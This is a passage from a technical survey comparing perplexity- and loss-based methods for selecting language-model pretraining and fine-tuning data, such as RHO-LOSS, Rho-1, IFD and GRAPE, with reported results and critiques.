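Marion and colleagues also tried two scores that take more compute. EL2N is the average length of the error vector. The memorization score is the fraction of the next 32 tokens that the reference model reproduces exactly when given the first 32 tokens of a sequence. The best EL2N selections came from the middle of the ranking, and the best memorization selections came from the least memorized text, so easy text was a poor choice by these measures too.

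Neither EL2N nor memorization beat training on the full dataset. When half the data was kept, the model trained on the best perplexity selection had a test perplexity 1.33% lower than the model trained on the best EL2N selection and 1.77% lower than the model trained on the best memorization selection. When 30% was kept, the differences were 2.1% and 1.6%.

However, the perplexity scores in this comparison came from the 52-billion-parameter model, while the EL2N scores came from models with 124 million parameters. When a 124-million-parameter reference model computed the perplexity scores instead, results were 2.2% worse. That gap is bigger than perplexity's 1.33% lead over EL2N, so the size of the reference model could account for the whole lead.

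The reference model does not need to be fully trained. Scores from a model 55% of the way through training worked about as well as those from the finished model, but scores taken at 14% barely distinguished the bands.

Kim and Baek (2024), in *Measuring Sample Importance in Data Pruning for Language Models*, add a term for rare words. The first term in their score is a text's mean loss under a small reference model. The second is the mean loss the text would have if a model predicted each word only from its overall frequency. They call the method entropy-based, although neither term is the entropy of a model's prediction. They discard the texts with the lowest sum of the two terms.

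A text's loss equals its frequency loss minus the reduction due to context, so the total is

score = 2 × frequency loss − reduction due to context

Rare words therefore count twice. Suppose a passage of everyday words and a passage of medical terms both have a mean loss of 3, but frequency losses of 6 and 9. Perplexity ranks them equally, while this method scores them 9 and 12 and discards the everyday passage first.

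Kim and Baek trained models with 125 million parameters on selections from 3 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned web corpus, and tested them on other corpora. On the One Billion Word benchmark, the model trained on all 3 billion tokens had a perplexity of 90.2. Discarding half the data using the combined score lowered this to 84.1, while discarding half using perplexity alone raised it to 91.1 and discarding half at random raised it to 97.1. On WikiText-103, discarding 20% using the combined score lowered perplexity from 52.2 to 48.4, but discarding half raised it to 54.2.

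However, differences of a few points may be noise. On the first benchmark, randomly discarding 30% gave 99.9, while discarding 40% gave 93.7. The method also favours documents that Seo and colleagues' frequency filter would remove for having too many rare tokens. In a cleaned corpus, such documents are probably more often technical than garbled.

### Test perplexity as a yardstick

Marion and colleagues judged their selections mainly by test perplexity, and Ankner and colleagues by task performance. The two measures gave conflicting results in the second study. The one-billion-parameter model trained on hard Pile text did better on the tasks than the model trained on everything, even though its test perplexity was worse (8.51, compared with 7.83). On Dolma, pruning improved the task average but raised test perplexity from 13.53 to 14.33.

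The test text is a random sample of the original dataset, so half of it is the kind of text the pruned model never trained on. Suppose a test set contains equal amounts of code and web text. If pruning raises the loss on code by 0.3 and lowers the loss on web text by 0.1, the mean loss rises by 0.1 and perplexity by about 11%. But the model is better at web text, which could be what the tasks require.

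Filtering data with a classifier can also worsen perplexity while improving task accuracy. In *Organize the Web* (2025), filtering with the FineWeb-Edu classifier raised held-out perplexity from 12.1 to 14.7 and average accuracy on nine tasks from 51.6% to 54.2%.

Test perplexity thus measures how well a model predicts the original dataset, including the parts that a filter removed on purpose. This may explain why the two studies disagree about small reference models. In Marion and colleagues' results, the best selection by the smallest reference model gave a test perplexity about 1.3% worse than no pruning, a figure calculated from the 0.97% and 2.2% differences. Selections by Ankner and colleagues' reference model, which was almost the same size, also worsened test perplexity but improved performance on tasks.

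Marion and colleagues fine-tuned some of their models on six tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. On every task, a model trained on data selected by EL2N scored highest, although EL2N had done worse than perplexity on the other measure. The margins over the best perplexity selection were all below two points, and on one task the standard deviation between runs was almost seven points. The result weakens the case that perplexity is the better method, but it is too noisy to establish that EL2N is.

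A task average has its own bias, because it depends on which tasks are included. For the three-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, pruning raised the world knowledge score from 21.82 to 25.80 and the language understanding score from 39.08 to 43.32, but it lowered the score for symbolic problems, such as arithmetic and logic, from 4.88 to 2.91. A developer who mainly wanted a coding assistant might have preferred the unpruned data.

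### Harder text or a different mixture

Selecting hard text nearly doubled the shares of two web sources in the Pile, Pile-CC and OpenWebText2, and cut the shares of research papers from arXiv and PubMed Central and of code from GitHub by at least two-thirds. The selection kept half of all texts, so a source's share could double only if every text from that source passed. The filter must therefore have kept nearly all the text from the two web sources and at most about a sixth of the papers and code.

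On the Pile, then, keeping hard text was nearly the same as keeping web pages. The tasks consist mostly of questions in ordinary English, so a random sample with the same mix of sources might have achieved much of the gain. This could also explain why the low-perplexity half, which must have contained most of the code and papers, did very poorly.

The mixture matters less on Dolma, where the share of web text could rise from 81% to at most 100%. Marion and colleagues used only web pages, and easy text was still the worst choice. Difficulty therefore probably has some effect of its own, although the proportions of topics and formats can shift even within a set of web pages.

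Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Counterfactual Gate-Support Decomposition*, describe an experiment that would separate the two effects. It compares models trained on four datasets of equal size:

| Dataset | Texts | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| A | Random | Original |
| B | Accepted by the filter | Original |
| C | Random | Produced by the filter |
| D | Accepted by the filter | Produced by the filter |

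The difference between A and B is the effect of choosing particular texts, and the difference between A and C is the effect of the mixture. Any remaining part of the difference between A and D is an interaction between the two.

Han and colleagues applied this to filters for training search models in Korean–English and Korean–Japanese. They found that the choice of texts had a clear effect in Korean–English and a marginal one in Korean–Japanese, but they detected no effect from the mixture. They did not test pretraining, where the mixture may matter much more.

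The design also needs enough accepted text from every source. At most a sixth of the Pile's papers and code passed the filter, so dataset B could contain at most a sixth as much text as the Pile.

*Organize the Web* made part of this comparison for two quality classifiers. It sorted web pages into 576 combinations of topic and format, measured the mixture each classifier selected, and trained one-billion-parameter models on random pages in the same proportions. Matching the mixture alone gave 84% of the average gain from the FineWeb-Edu classifier but only 35% of the gain from the fastText classifier of *DataComp-LM*. Because the two classifiers differed so much, a perplexity filter would need its own test.

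### Later tests

Seo and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on Dolma that also kept the middle half, so their experiment is an independent test of that band. The higher average and the lower score on symbolic problems are consistent with Ankner and colleagues' results.

*AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from selecting the middle band of perplexity. It used Qwen2.5-0.5B as the reference model to select about 2.6% of the documents in ClimbMix, a heavily filtered web dataset of 400 billion tokens. The target models had between 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters. At every size, the middle band gave a higher loss on held-out ClimbMix text than random selection. That comparison is biased towards random selection, but the middle band also did worse on tasks at four of the five sizes. At 1.3 billion parameters, the average score on 22 tasks was 25.4 for the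 middle band and 26.1 for random selection, although the difference is not much larger than the variation between runs.

Other filters also performed poorly on ClimbMix. A fastText classifier scored 24.7 at the largest size. Earlier filtering and a lack of variety may explain the poor results, as with Nemotron-CC.

In their main experiment, Meng and colleagues used AI agents to write selection programs, test them on small models and revise them. The best program for lowering held-out loss chose a third of its documents at random. It scored the rest partly on low perplexity, but gave perplexity little weight unless a document also had varied vocabulary and phrasing. This separates fluent prose from repetitive text. The best program for improving task scores chose half its documents at random and favored documents about a third of the way up the perplexity ranking. At the largest size, it scored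 27.3 on the tasks.

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) estimated the influence of individual texts without training a new model for each perplexity band. It sorted samples of the Pythia models' training data into five equal bands. Early and late in training, each band accounted for about a fifth of the total influence. Midway through, the highest-perplexity band's share rose to about 25% and the lowest's fell to about 15%. The best band may therefore change during training, and a single selection made beforehand can't account for that.

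The best perplexity range can also depend on the task. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compared the perplexity of code samples with their estimated influence on three programming benchmarks. For HumanEval-Java, influence was higher at low and high perplexity than in the middle. For DS-1000, it rose with perplexity and then slowly declined, and for MBPP it rose steadily. The differences were all small, and the study concludes that perplexity is ineffective for finding influential code.

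### How the amount of data affects the choice

Pruning helps less when data is scarce, because the model must repeat the remaining text more often. Ankner and colleagues varied the amount of available text while keeping the length of training fixed. Pruning half the data helped when training would otherwise have made at most two passes through the full data, or four through the pruned data. With more repetition, the gain disappeared.

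*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) analyzes mathematically how the best choice of training examples depends on the amount of data. The model is a simple classifier that separates points with a flat boundary, trained on P examples with N coordinates each. An example is hard if whoever selects the data estimates that it lies close to the boundary.

If P is much larger than N, the labels are correct, and the estimate of the boundary is accurate, it is best to keep only the 2N hardest examples. With 40 coordinates and 40,000 examples, that is 80 examples, or 0.2%. Intuitively, examples far from the boundary give little information about exactly where it lies. For a classifier trained with squared error, the error rate then falls in proportion to N/P instead of √(N/P), so 100 times as much data cuts it to a hundredth instead of a tenth.

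When examples are scarce, it is best to keep some fraction of the easiest ones if the estimate of the boundary is excellent, and otherwise to keep all the examples. Sorscher and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2022 but did not prove that these choices were optimal.

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, prove that for a fixed selection ratio and plentiful data, it is best to keep the hardest examples if the labels are correct and the easiest if the labels come from a poor source. In their simulations of small and large datasets with good and poor labels, keeping a small set of hard examples beat using all the data only when the dataset was large and its labels were good.

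In language modelling, the next token serves as the label, and a garbled page is like an example with wrong labels. By this analogy, developers should keep hard text when they have plenty of clean data and move towards easier text when the data is noisy or scarce. The results on the Pile and Dolma fit that pattern, but the change in mixture explains the Pile result at least as well. The theory is also limited because the example fully determines the correct label in the classifier, whereas even a perfect model of English can't always predict the next word. High perplexity therefore doesn't necessarily mean that there is more to learn.

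"Budget" can also mean the share of data kept rather than the total amount available. In fine-tuning, Zhang and Gross favour easy examples when keeping most of a dataset, and a random sample from the middle of the difficulty range when keeping very little.

ClimbMix would be a good dataset for testing the theory's prediction, since it is clean and far larger than Meng and colleagues needed for their models. But they did not test the high-perplexity band, and the best programs their agents found gave priority to text with fairly low perplexity.

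## Comparing two losses to find relevant or learnable text

The target model's loss can be high both on text it has yet to learn and on noise that no model could predict. Comparing it with a reference model's loss on the same text often distinguishes the two, if the reference model has trained on suitable data.

Suppose a target model scores a randomly generated access key, a sentence about a recent event and a standard cookie notice. The reference model has trained on other articles about the event.

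| Text | Target model's loss | Reference model's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random key | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| New fact | 2.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Boilerplate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The key and the new fact look equally worth training on if judged only by the target model's loss. The difference between the two losses, called the excess loss, is high only for the fact.

"Learnable" here means only that other text makes this text easier to predict. If only one document reported the event, the reference model would predict that document as badly as it predicts the key. If the key were in the reference data, it could get the highest excess loss of the three.

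The subtraction cancels the entropy of the text's source, which contributes equally to both losses, and leaves only the difference between the two models' divergences from that source. A high excess loss indicates text relevant to a particular field if the reference model was trained on data from that field, or text that is learnable in general if it was trained on data from the same source as the target model's.

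### Cross-entropy difference

The oldest of these methods looks for relevant text. Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, wanted to build language models for uses such as machine translation, where text from the right domain is scarce and general text is plentiful. They trained one model on the in-domain text and another on a random sample of the general pool, then scored each sentence s in the pool:

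score(s) = H_in(s) − H_general(s)

H is the mean loss per word under each model. The method keeps every sentence that scores below a threshold. If the domain is parliamentary debate, "Thank you very much" has a low loss under both models and scores about zero. "The sitting was suspended at noon" has a much lower loss under the in-domain model, so its score is negative.

Moore and Lewis justify the score by assuming that some unknown part of the pool is statistically like the in-domain text. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a sentence belongs to this part is proportional to its probability under the in-domain model divided by its probability under the general one. The score is the negative logarithm of that ratio, divided by the sentence's length.

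Dividing the log ratio by sentence length is essential. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the undivided ratio had a −0.92 correlation with length, so selecting by it mostly picked very short sentences and was not significantly better than choosing at random. Dividing by length changed the correlation to 0.04.

The experiment used 48 million tokens of European Parliament proceedings as the in-domain text and 3.4 billion tokens of news as the pool. The table gives the best result for each method, measured by perplexity on later proceedings. Klakow's method removes each candidate from the pool in turn and measures how much worse a word-frequency model then predicts the in-domain text.

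| Selection method | Share of pool kept | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 100% | 135 |
| Low loss under the in-domain model | 36% | 124 |
| Klakow's method | 21% | 111 |
| Cross-entropy difference | under 7% | 101 |

Selecting text with two models instead of one roughly tripled the improvement over using the whole pool, with less than a fifth as much text. The scoring also took very little compute, since both models were 4-gram models trained on about 48 million tokens.

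Moore and Lewis had not yet tested whether lower perplexity led to better translations. *Data Selection with Fewer Words* (Axelrod, 2015) describes an extension of their method that scores both languages of a translated sentence pair. Training on the most relevant 1% to 20% of the data produced translation systems that were smaller and faster, and often better.

Because the score subtracts the general model's loss from the in-domain model's loss, a sentence can rank highly because the general model predicts it unusually badly. For example, a sentence with an in-domain loss of 6 and a general loss of 9 scores −3. It ranks above a sentence with losses of 2 and 3, which scores −1, even though the in-domain model predicts the second sentence far better.

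The method also needs two clearly different corpora. A later method, *cynical selection*, responds to this weakness. According to the paper's abstract (reproduced in a discussion group notice, Clippers' *Christian leads discussion of Cynical selection of LM training data*), the Moore–Lewis score places the two corpora at opposite ends of one spectrum. If both come from the same distribution, every sentence scores zero, so the score cannot rank them. The 2017 paper, *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data*, reports better results than the Moore–Lewis score when choosing a subset of a large translation corpus.

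### RHO-LOSS

Moore and Lewis scored their pool once, before training. But text that is worth learning at the start of training may be redundant by the end. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, therefore update one of the two losses throughout training. Their method, RHO-LOSS (reducible holdout loss selection), uses the score

score = current loss of the target model − loss of a reference model trained on held-out data

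At each step, the method draws a large random batch, scores every example in it and trains on the 10% with the highest scores. An example the model has already learned has a low first loss, and a mislabelled one has a high second loss, so both score low.

The formula comes from asking which example, if the model trained on it, would most reduce the loss on the held-out data. Trying each one would take far too much computation, but by Bayes' rule, an example would help a model predict the held-out data if the held-out data would help it predict the example. The exact version of the second loss needs a model trained on both the held-out data and everything the target model has trained on so far. Mindermann and colleagues replace it with a small model trained once, on the held-out data alone. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the rankings from the resulting score had a correlation of 0.51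 with those from a much closer approximation that takes more computation.

They tested the method mostly on image classification. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with the original labels and with 10% of the images randomly relabeled.

| Examples selected | Original labels | 10% random labels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 87% | 85% |
| High loss under the target model | 90% | 28% |
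| Low loss under the reference model | 60% | 62% |
| High difference (RHO-LOSS) | 91% | 91% |

Selecting images with high loss works on clean data but fails badly when labels are noisy, because it picks the mislabelled images. Selecting images with low reference loss avoids these but keeps picking images the model has already learned. On noisy data, selecting by the difference between the two losses works much better than selecting by either loss alone.

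On Clothing-1M, a set of over a million web images with many wrong labels, RHO-LOSS matched the best accuracy of ordinary training in about an eighteenth of the steps, averaged over several network designs. Compute fell by much less, a factor of 2.7 in the main test, including the compute used to train the reference model. Scoring ten examples for every one used takes about 3.3 times as much compute as the training step. Scoring can run in parallel on other machines, which saves time but doesn't reduce the total compute.

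The reference model can be weaker than the target model. The one for Clothing-1M trained on a tenth of the data and reached 62% accuracy, while the target model reached 72%. In other image tests, a reference model with 21 times fewer parameters worked as well as a full-sized one. This may not hold for text, where RHO-LOSS could treat a proof too advanced for the small model as noise. The method also gives low scores to kinds of examples that are rare in the held-out data, and Mindermann and colleagues warn that this could affect performance on data about minority groups.

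An untrained language model gives every token about the same loss, so at first the score is highest for text with low perplexity under the reference model. As the target model learns this easy text, the score starts to favour harder text.

Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, tested RHO-LOSS on language model pretraining and found no benefit. They trained versions of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, for 6, 12 or 24 hours, counting the time spent on scoring but not the time spent on the reference model. After 24 hours, RHO-LOSS had a worse validation loss than ordinary training (2.16 compared with 2.10) and a lower average GLUE score (77.8 compared with 78.3). They then repeated the 12-hour run without counting the scoring time, which would have made it 5.3 times as long. RHO-LOSS had a slightly better validation loss (2.19 compared with 2.21), but its GLUE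 score was still lower (77.2 compared with 77.8).

The image experiments made many passes over data with many wrong labels, so they had more redundancy and noise to avoid. Kaddour and colleagues' main runs made less than one pass over C4. They also had to keep or discard whole sequences, and a sequence's mean loss can hide a mixture of learnable and unpredictable tokens.

A successor, *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025), also aims to lower held-out loss, but it estimates each example's contribution through in-context learning, a language model's ability to use examples in its prompt without changing its weights. The resulting scores can be used to select examples or to weight them during training.

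### Rho-1

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, apply excess loss to individual tokens. They first tracked how token losses change in ordinary training by continuing to pretrain TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 15 billion tokens of OpenWebMath, a collection of web pages about mathematics. After every billion tokens, they measured the loss on about 320,000 validation tokens, which they sorted into four types.

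| Change in loss | Share of tokens | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed low | 51% | The model had already learned them |
| Fell from high to low | 26% | The model learned them during this training |
| Rose from low to high | 12% | Unclear |
| Stayed high | 11% | They are inherently hard to predict |

Only about a quarter of the tokens therefore showed a clear improvement. To concentrate training on such tokens, Lin and colleagues trained a reference model on high-quality text and scored every token x:

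excess loss(x) = loss of the target model on x − loss of the reference model on x

The loss included only the highest-scoring 60% of tokens for TinyLlama and 70% for Mistral-7B. The models still read the other tokens as context.

For mathematics, the reference data was 500 million tokens of GPT-written and curated material. The reference model and the target model started from the same base model, so at the start of training, excess loss is the general model's loss minus the in-domain model's loss. This is the Moore–Lewis score with the sign reversed, calculated for each token.

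Training on selected tokens raised accuracy by a large margin. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and MATH (competition problems) after training on OpenWebMath in the ordinary way and with selected tokens.

| Model and training | GSM8K | MATH | Average of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, all tokens | 6.4% | 2.4% | 21.6% |
| TinyLlama, selected tokens | 29.8% | 14.0% | 38.1% |
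| Mistral-7B, all tokens | 42.9% | 22.2% | 55.8% |
| Mistral-7B, selected tokens | 66.9% | 31.0% | 66.2% |

Lin and colleagues also trained TinyLlama on 80 billion tokens of general text, code and mathematics, using a reference model for general text. Selecting tokens raised the average score on 15 benchmarks by 6.8 points.

Much of the gain on mathematics probably depends on the reference data, which the baseline models did not use. Worked problems and solutions are closer to the test questions than most web pages are, and selecting tokens with a model trained on them can carry over some of that advantage. Lin and colleagues also trained a reference model on OpenWebMath itself and selected tokens by its loss and entropy, without subtracting another model's loss. The average on six mathematics tasks rose from 21.5% to at most 24.8%. Excess loss with the high-quality reference data had raised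 the same average to 44.1%.

Discarding 40% of the tokens saves less than 40% of the compute. *Flatter Tokens are More Valuable for Speculative Draft Model Training* (2026) explains that the forward pass must still cover the whole sequence to provide context, and that standard software also runs the backward pass over the full length. Its method therefore discards whole examples instead. The reference model also takes compute. By the usual estimate, training it and scoring OpenWebMath with it would add about 43% to the compute for the first run. That would still be worthwhile if the gains are as large as Lin and colleagues found, since their models matched the baseline's accuracy 5 to 10 times faster.

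Later tests found much less benefit. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *ESLM*, trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model from scratch on general text, with an ordinary language model as the reference. Average accuracy on nine tasks was 38.53% with Rho-1 and 38.52% with normal training. Normal training took 5.3 hours to reach the target validation loss. Their own method, which selects by the target model's loss or entropy, took 9.9 to 11.7 hours, and Rho-1 took nearly twice as long as their method.

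Rho-1 had a clearer effect in fine-tuning. In *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 40,000 mathematics problems with solutions and compared Rho-1 with random selection and with training on everything. The table gives accuracy on MATH, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Everything | Random selection | Rho-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.7% | 11.3% | 14.7% |
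| Gemma-3-4B | 22.9% | 18.0% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.4% | 45.8% | 47.3% |

Excess loss beat random selection on all three models, so it does identify more useful tokens. But discarding the other tokens brought no real gain on any model and lowered accuracy on two. A cleaned set of solutions has far less noise to remove than a collection of web pages. *ssToken* (2025), which introduced another token selection method for fine-tuning, reports substantial gains over full-data training for methods that use a reference model. In this retest, however, the ssToken method scored 13.9%, 23.3% and 49.2%, also no clear improvement over full-data training.

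Separate evidence suggests that selecting tokens can be better than selecting documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed text from pretraining data to keep a model from learning about an unwanted subject. At every scale tested, filtering tokens harmed the model's predictions on other text less than filtering documents did, when both gave the same loss on the unwanted subject. The filter did not compare two losses, so the result supports selecting tokens, as Rho-1 does, but not the score Rho-1 uses to select them.

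### Instruction-following difficulty

The two losses can also come from a single model that reads the same answer in different contexts. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, use this to choose examples for supervised fine-tuning. For a question Q and an answer A, their instruction-following difficulty (IFD) score is

IFD = loss of A given Q / loss of A alone

Suppose an answer has a mean loss of 2.0 on its own. If the question lowers this to 0.4, the score is 0.2, and the model already makes good use of the question. If the loss falls only to 1.8, the score is 0.9, and the question barely helps. A score above 1 means that the question makes the answer harder to predict. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the question and answer do not belong together, and discard the example. They then keep the examples with the highest scores below 1.

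This is almost the reverse of RHO-LOSS, which prefers examples where additional information greatly lowers the loss. Li and colleagues assume that when the question doesn't help the model predict the answer, the model hasn't yet learned to follow it. That is reasonable for a clean dataset, but the score can't confirm it. If the question asks for a random password, the ratio will be close to 1 however good the model is. In their later work on gradients, they acknowledge that a high score can indicate an ambiguous or unhelpful instruction.

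That work also describes IFD as a ratio of perplexities, which can rank examples differently than a ratio of losses does. Suppose one answer's loss falls from 2.0 to 1.0 when the model reads the question, and another's falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The ratios of the losses are 0.50 and 0.25, so the first example counts as harder. The ratios of the perplexities are 0.37 and 0.74, so the second counts as harder.

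The method needs only one model, which Li and colleagues first trained briefly on 1,000 varied examples so that it could follow instructions. They then used it to score each answer twice. A later paper, *Superfiltering*, found that good prompting can make the brief training unnecessary and that small models rank examples consistently with large ones.

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the top 5% of Alpaca, a set of 52,002 machine-written examples. GPT-4 rated this model's answers above those of the official Alpaca model, which was trained on the full set. In a smaller comparison with human judges, the new model won 49 times out of 100 and lost 26. Models trained on a random 5%, 10% or 15% did worse than the official model, and models trained on examples with low IFD scores did worst.

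Results on standard tests were more mixed. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 41.7% to 36.5%. On another dataset, WizardLM, keeping the top 10% lowered the average over four benchmarks from 52.8% to 51.6%, although GPT-4 again preferred the resulting model's answers. Length could explain part of this preference. The later words of a long answer depend more on its earlier words than on the question, which pushes the ratio towards 1. Language models used as judges also often favour longer answers.

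A random selection of equal size is an important control for any such method. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) selected the 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning from a set of 62,562. A model trained on them scored 69.5, the same as one trained on the full set. A model trained on a random 15,607 scored 69.0, a difference well within the noise. The study did not select by IFD, but it shows that a small selected set can match the full data even when the selection method contributes nothing.

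### Perplexity correlations

Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, replace the pair of models with 90 public ones. They look for websites on which the models with better benchmark scores also have lower loss. Stronger models predict random keys no better than weaker ones, and nearly all models predict boilerplate well, so loss on either kind of text should correlate little with benchmark scores. The method can therefore separate useful text from noise without a specially trained reference model.

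They measured each model's loss in bits per byte, because the models use different tokenizers, on 9,841 web domains. For a domain j, the estimator adds up a comparison for every pair of models k and l:

γ(j) = Σ sign(error of k − error of l) × (loss rank of k − loss rank of l)

The error is the model's error rate on the chosen benchmark, and the loss rank is the model's position when all the models are sorted from lowest to highest loss on that domain. Suppose three models have error rates of 20%, 40% and 60%. Their loss ranks are 1, 2 and 3 on one domain, and 2, 3 and 1 on another. Counting each pair once, the first domain scores 4 and the second −2, so the first is the better source of training data. Using ranks keeps a few extreme losses from dominating the result.

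The method then takes all the text from each domain, starting with the highest-scoring, until it has enough tokens. Thrush and colleagues also trained a fastText classifier to recognize pages from the chosen domains. Using it to select individual pages instead of whole domains slightly improved the results.

On average, γ provably ranks the domains correctly by how strongly their losses predict benchmark performance, assuming that a model's losses on different domains are independent. That assumption can't hold closely, because a large model tends to have a lower loss than a small one on almost every domain. A correlation also doesn't show that training on a domain would improve scores, which is why the training experiments matter.

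In the first experiments, Thrush and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models on 3.2 billion tokens each and ranked the selection methods on eight benchmarks, half of them in languages other than English. The average rank was 1.75 for perplexity correlations, 3.75 for no selection and 4.5 for DSIR. The fastText classifier from *DataComp-LM* averaged 3.75 with its usual English filter. It outperformed perplexity correlations only when the researchers manually matched the language filter to each benchmark, which brought its average rank to 1.375.

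They published the plan for the next experiments before running them. These used models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and, in English, measured the average score on 22 benchmarks. On the *DataComp-LM* project's raw web text, perplexity correlations beat the project's classifier, and the advantage grew with model size. On text the project had already filtered heavily, they brought no benefit. This was partly predictable, because the correlations in the filtered text all lay between 0.23 and 0.33 and so differed little between domains. In the raw text they ranged from −0.07 to 0.32.

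The method scores text without training new language models, but it must run 90 existing ones over a sample of every domain. Its predictions also depend on which models are public. They were accurate for models with unusual designs, but less accurate for many models trained on unusual data, such as code, multilingual text or the output of GPT-4. The estimates may therefore undervalue kinds of data that few existing models were trained on.

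*Predictive Data Selection* (2025) also selects text by how well models' losses on it predict their abilities. It tested this on models with up to 3 billion parameters, and for the largest model it selected 10% of a pool of 1 trillion tokens.

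## Choosing fine-tuning data the model already finds likely

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer chooses which prompts to keep and which response the model should learn for each. Perplexity can guide both choices, but it measures something different in each case. When correct answers to the same question differ in perplexity, the difference mostly reflects wording, format and method of solution. When the answers are to different questions, it also reflects their subject matter, so discarding high-perplexity answers can discard the hardest material. A developer can therefore leave out the easiest questions and still train on the lowest-perplexity answer to each of the rest.

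### Answers written by models

Models often learn more from answers written by another model than from answers written by humans. In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) fine-tuned chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B on mathematics, commonsense and programming questions, using up to 1,000 at a time. Before training, Mistral solved 18.5% of the algebra problems in MATH and 41.3% of the problems in GSM8K. Training on human solutions raised these scores only to 20.6% and 43.4%, while training on GPT-4's solutions to the same questions raised them to 30.2% and 59.7%.

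Both chat models assigned much lower perplexity to the model-written answers than to the human ones. Ren and colleagues conclude that a model learns better from answers that are familiar to it, where "familiar" means only that the model predicts them well.

Greater detail alone doesn't explain the benefit of training on GPT-4's solutions. When GPT-4 was asked to work step by step, its algebra solutions grew from 329 to 452 tokens, but Mistral's accuracy after training on them fell from 30.2% to 23.9%. When GPT-4 instead expanded the human solutions in their own style, they averaged 484 tokens and accuracy was 22.3%.

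Ren and colleagues ran a more direct test using paraphrases. They had GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 write answers and then reword them, and sorted the versions into a low-perplexity and a high-perplexity set. Training on the low-perplexity set gave better results in all 12 comparisons. For Mistral on algebra with GPT-4's answers, accuracy was 30.3% at a perplexity of 2.10 and 23.1% at 4.66. However, all six accuracies for Claude's low-perplexity set are identical to those for its original answers, so the test apparently compared originals with paraphrases. A paraphrase can also be less clear than the original, and the test can't separate the effect of clarity from that of perplexity.

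In a third experiment, the chat models answered the questions themselves, and GPT-4 corrected their mistakes, changing as little as possible. The table shows the results for Mistral, with accuracy averaged over the five tasks.

| Training answers | Perplexity | Mean length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own | 3.81 | 165 | 46.8% |
| Llama 2's, with corrections | 3.51 | 132 | 46.9% |
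| Mistral's, with corrections | 2.47 | 134 | 46.8% |

Ren and colleagues take this as evidence that familiarity helps, because the corrected answers should be less detailed and less well reasoned than GPT-4's. But the table also shows no further gain on average from lowering the perplexity of model-written answers from 3.81 to 2.47.

Familiar answers also need sound reasoning. Mistral scored 68.0% on the commonsense questions after training on human explanations, but only 58.6% after training on its own correct answers, many of which relied on bad reasoning. Training on a model's own answers can still cause less forgetting.

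### The most probable answer in a pool

*The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) introduces GRAPE, a method for selecting fine-tuning data. For each prompt, GRAPE collects answers from several sources, computes their probability under the target model and keeps the most probable.

The first test used about 80,800 coding, mathematics and logic prompts from a dataset called UltraInteract. Six other models supplied about ten extra answers per prompt, and a check of the final answers removed the wrong ones. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's average scores on coding and mathematics tests after training on different answers.

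| Training answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original dataset | 36.8 |
| Answers from Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest model used | 38.8 |
| Random answers from the pool, three times as many | 31.7 |
| GRAPE's selection | 41.5 |

The strongest model was therefore not the best source of answers for this student. The poor result with three times the data is harder to interpret, because more than 40% of the drop from the original dataset came from one test, in which the model solves MATH problems by writing programs. The comparison also doesn't include a random selection of the same size as GRAPE's.

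Zhang and colleagues included that control in a second test. They combined the published fine-tuning data of two open models, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, and found about 350,000 prompts with at least two different answers. The table gives average scores on tests of coding, mathematics, knowledge, reasoning and instruction following.

| Answers kept | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
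| Least probable | 30.8 | 25.5 | 42.6 |
| One at random | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
| All 1.03 million | 34.2 | 29.9 | 44.8 |
| Most probable (GRAPE) | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |

(The paper labels the first row "Highest", but its list of baselines shows that these must be the least probable answers.) With the same prompts, all three models scored lowest when trained on the least probable answers, higher with random ones and highest with the most probable. This is the best evidence for choosing likely answers. GRAPE's Llama model also beat the published Tulu 3 fine-tuned model, which scored 32.4 after two passes over 939,000 examples. About half of its lead came from a single coding test, and the Tulu model was slightly better on MMLU.

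It is unclear whether GRAPE adjusts for response length. Its formula ranks answers by the probability of the whole response, which falls with every token. Suppose one answer has 100 tokens with a mean loss of 0.5, and another has 300 tokens with a mean loss of 0.3. Their total losses are 50 and 90, so the formula selects the first, while perplexity would select the second. However, *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAPE as using the average log-probability per token.

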